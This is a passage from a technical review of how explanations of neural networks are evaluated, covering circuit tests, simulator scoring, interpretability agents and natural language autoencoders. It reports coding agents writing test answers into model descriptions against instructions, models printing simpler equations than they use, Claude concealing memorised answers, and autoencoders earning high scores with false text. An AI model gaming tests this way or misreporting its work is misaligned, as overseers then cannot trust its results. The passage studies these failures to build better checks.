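| Removal of other tasks' circuits | Parts that every task needs | A task-specific circuit with the wrong steps | Yes |
| New templates | A rule that only fits the search prompts | A wrong rule that agrees on the new prompts too | Yes |
| Worst prompts | Rare failures hidden by an average | Failures on prompts outside the pool | No, if a separate pool remains |
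| Equivalence and independence tests | Differences from the model too large for chance | Wrong steps with similar results, and faults too small for the sample | Yes |
| Minimality test | Unneeded edges | Missing edges, and edges that cancel | No |
| Models with a known circuit | A search or score that prefers wrong circuits | Problems that arise only in larger, trained models | Yes, for at least some of the models |
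| Published components | Omission of known parts | Errors in the published account | Yes |

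## When language-model agents write the explanation

A search over edges can exploit a test only through the score it gets back. An AI agent can also open the file that contains the test questions, and it may have read the published answers during training. Its explanation is usually text, so scoring it requires a reader, whose knowledge and mistakes also affect the score.

### Scoring text by prediction

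The usual score comes from a second model, the simulator, which reads the explanation and predicts what the explained system will do. For a neuron, the simulator gets a label such as "years" and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word of a new text. The score measures how well these predictions match the real responses. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models. For example, if a model refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "bomb", an explanation that states this rule lets a reader predict every refusal.

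An ablation score depends on what the named parts of the network can do while the rest is replaced. A simulation score involves no change to the network and depends only on whether the text leads to correct predictions. Suppose a neuron responds to every four-digit number, and all the four-digit numbers in the test texts are years. The label "years" would get a perfect score, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron doesn't respond to a four-digit price. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limit in 2023, when they introduced automatic labels for GPT-2's neurons. The simulator can also fill gaps in an explanation with information from its training.

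Researchers have started to optimise explanations of features, the readable units that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal signals. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them and refines them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) goes further by repeatedly training the explainer on its own better-scoring candidates. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), trained explainers beat the reference labels on a simulator's score. The reference labels may have been poor, since they scored only 43 out of 100, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the new explanations are more accurate or merely suit the simulator better.

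### Agents that could read their own test

The clearest measurements of this problem are in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex designed regression models for tables of data, such as one that predicts house prices from eight columns. The models are not circuits, and the tests involve no ablation.

Each candidate is a Python class that can fit itself to data, make predictions and print a description of itself. The agent edits the class, runs two evaluations, logs the results and tries again. One evaluation ranks the candidate's prediction errors on 65 datasets. The other gives GPT-4o the printed description and counts how many questions it answers correctly. A typical test works as follows:

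1. Generate data from a known rule, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with an irrelevant third column x₂.
2. Fit the candidate to the data and print its description, for example y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. Ask GPT-4o what the model predicts for x₀ = 2 when the other columns are 0. The right answer is 5.97.

Other questions are about which column matters most, how the output changes with an input, or which input would produce a given output. The agents worked with 43 development tests, and Singh and colleagues kept another 157 for the final evaluation.

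Nine runs produced 467 working models. Among the 16 existing methods used for comparison, accurate models were hard to read. The most accurate, TabPFN, passed 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but was much less accurate. One of the new models, HingeEBM, came close to TabPFN's accuracy and passed 71%.

The prompt told the agents not to write down the test answers without building a real model, but some put the answers in the printed description anyway. The resulting models did well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. The problem was most visible in the run with Codex at its highest reasoning effort.

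Across the remaining 228 models in the comparison, development and held-out scores had a correlation of r = 0.65, so development scores account for about 42% of the variation in held-out scores. Even this figure is optimistic for someone with no held-out tests, because Singh and colleagues left out a group of models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores. Part of a drop can also come from the mix of questions, since the held-out set has 26 or 27 questions in each of six categories, while the development set has between 2 and 17 per category.

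### A simple equation with a second model behind it

HingeEBM's high held-out score conceals a subtler problem. The model predicts in two stages:

prediction = piecewise-linear part + correction

The correction is a boosted model fitted to the variation that the first part leaves unexplained, if enough remains. The printed description omits the correction and simplifies the first part to a single straight line.

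Singh and colleagues show what it prints for data in which the slope for x₂ is 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below:

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

At x₀ = x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −2, this equation gives −3.2, while the rule behind the data gives −0.6. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", a method that neither stage uses.

The held-out tests are a weak check on this because they fit the class to new, mostly simple artificial data, where the line may be almost exact and the correction may never switch on. The accuracy score comes from the 65 benchmark datasets, where the correction can have a much larger effect. The two scores therefore come from different fitted models, and neither depends on the readable equation matching the accurate predictions on the same data.

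Of the ten models Singh and colleagues highlight, at least four of the five most accurate print something simpler than what they use to predict. Some of the apparent progress in combining accuracy with readability therefore comes from using one model to make predictions and showing the reader another. Running the printed equation on the benchmark datasets and reporting its accuracy next to the full model's would be a direct check.

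A simplified equation can still be useful. When Singh and colleagues gave the new models to four data-analysis agents, the agents' ratings rose by 8% to 73% on 13 research questions. GPT-4o gave the ratings, using expert analyses for reference. Pointing the agents to two standard packages instead made little difference. In a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice a small effect of gender. Before relying on that finding, one would want to check whether the full model shows the same effect.

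An agent that explains a circuit could make the same mistake by describing the main path and leaving out the components that correct it.

### Agents that explain published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to work out what each component does after a circuit search. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the circuit's components and 20 prompts. It can look at where a head attends, use the logit lens to see which next words a component's output favours, and test a component with resample ablation.

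In each round, the agent reviews the latest results, writes a few hypotheses and chooses new experiments, often using its own prompts. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar roles and describes each group.

The researchers compared the agent's results with published accounts of six circuits. Two were for IOI, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others were for predicting a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box holds an object. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, though it seldom agreed with them completely. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one go, did about as well.

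Some of these matches are easy to get. In the later-year circuit, one published group contains only MLP layers and the other only attention heads, so a vague description could be enough for the judge to accept a match. The published accounts can also be wrong, and an agent would then lose marks for a correct description. For example, one head in Pythia-160M is described as attending to the previous word, but in 150 samples of ordinary text that word got the most attention only 42% of the time.

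Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Claude was asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles mostly correctly. GPT-5 remembered parts of the circuit too, so both the agent and its judge had seen the answer. The memorisation was hard to notice because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made errors that made its explanations look like independent work. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude didn't recall the paper but guessed a similar algorithm from one example prompt.

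To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled results into the real ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

On IOI, accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise and fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. The fall shows that Claude wasn't working from memory alone. The steady accuracy at moderate noise is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.6, the name gets about 32%, and some random word may get 48%. Claude could still find the pattern by comparing many prompts, because the name recurs and the random word changes, but it could also have remembered the answer.

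### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test makes two separate exchanges, one of the weights that determine where a head attends and one of those that determine what it copies. It measures each change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

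distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping where they attend + √JSD after swapping what they copy)

A silhouette score then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all heads. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative if heads are typically closer to another group than to their own.

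| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-go system, average | Correlation with agreement with experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

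The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, so the test detects something real. The test also shows a gap between the agent and the experts on three of the five tasks, which the earlier comparison had partly hidden. The last column gives the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette and its agreement with the experts' groups. For Pythia-160M, this correlation is practically zero.

Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it scores the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look interchangeable, whatever they do. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so swapping them can change the output even when both do the same job.

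### Text trained to rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders put much more optimisation pressure on text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation (the residual stream at one layer and position) and describes it in words. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

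FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. With these measures the text stays readable, and five tests with known answers showed that it became more informative over training. But its writing quality declined, and it kept making false claims about the input at roughly the same rate.

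The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the clearest example of false text that scores well. It describes two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude also judged how many of the resulting claims were true of the input text.

| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
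|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, although over 99% of the claims made by one of them were false. Optimisation also made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful, but it did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

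A few correct words may account for most of the score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Šekrst and Geld explain that, in general, the text has to identify the activation, and a false description can do that.

Explanations of larger models contain a higher share of true claims. According to the same post, Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 gets 64% of claims about themes right, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of the small model whose claims were mostly false, so FVE is a poor guide to truthfulness across models.

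In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing studied the effect of increasing pressure by training twelve autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and testing them throughout on tasks an auditor might care about. All the scores they tracked improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Scores for finding a secret word or an artificially inserted concept continued to improve. Stopping training at the highest reward would therefore produce a worse tool for some purposes than stopping after 100 steps.

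When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly by penalising false claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For one university notice, the baseline description named the wrong universities, while the new one mentioned only an academic event, "likely university setting". Using a truth reward for only the last 50 steps worked better. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was some sensitivity to inserted concepts.

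These descriptions can still contain real information about the model. Qwen3-8B identified authors' ages, their native languages or a book's period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text under almost all of 32 question wordings. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, to test whether a verbaliser only rewrites the input. The same input produced three different answers, which rewriting can't explain.

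### Precautions and the evidence for them

Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the test questions and expected answers behind an interface that gives the agent a score. This would stop the agent from copying answers into a description. It could still overfit more slowly, because it learns a little about the test from each score, and the longest run tried 165 models. The final evaluation therefore still needs fresh questions.

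Regrading with a different model can show how much a result depends on the original grader. Singh and colleagues regraded 41 models with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the new scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. GPT-5.4 was stricter, often because it declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. When GPT-5.4 also graded during the search, the agent chose different kinds of model. The most readable of these passed 73% of the 157 held-out tests, only about six more tests than linear regression. For published circuits, it also helps to ask the grader beforehand what it has memorised about them.

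The record should include every attempt, because the best of many will look better than it is. In Singh and colleagues' set-up, the agent adds each model's name, idea and scores to a file, and ten runs tried 716 models in total. A single entry could be misleading. On Haklay and colleagues' acronym task, the agent's groupings had an average silhouette score of −0.02, but the best one reached 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using this score to choose between runs, which is reasonable if a different test then evaluates the chosen grouping.

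Another useful control is to remove the evidence and see how much of the score remains. An agent can answer once before running any experiments and once with shuffled results. For text that describes activations, the control is to reconstruct them from the input alone. Bazzani and Mossing trained one verbaliser on twelve neighbouring positions, and its descriptions quoted long stretches of the input. The verbaliser reached an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the input, without the description, reached 0.64.

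Paraphrasing a description tests whether it contains a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their descriptions, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor must therefore be using mostly the ordinary meaning. FVE is less useful for checking individual claims. Deleting true claims lowered it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

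Changing the model's activations is a stronger test of an explanation than rereading the text. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, its autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld point out about a similar experiment that this kind of result shows that the state affects the output, but not whether the state is, for example, a belief or just a tendency to produce certain words.
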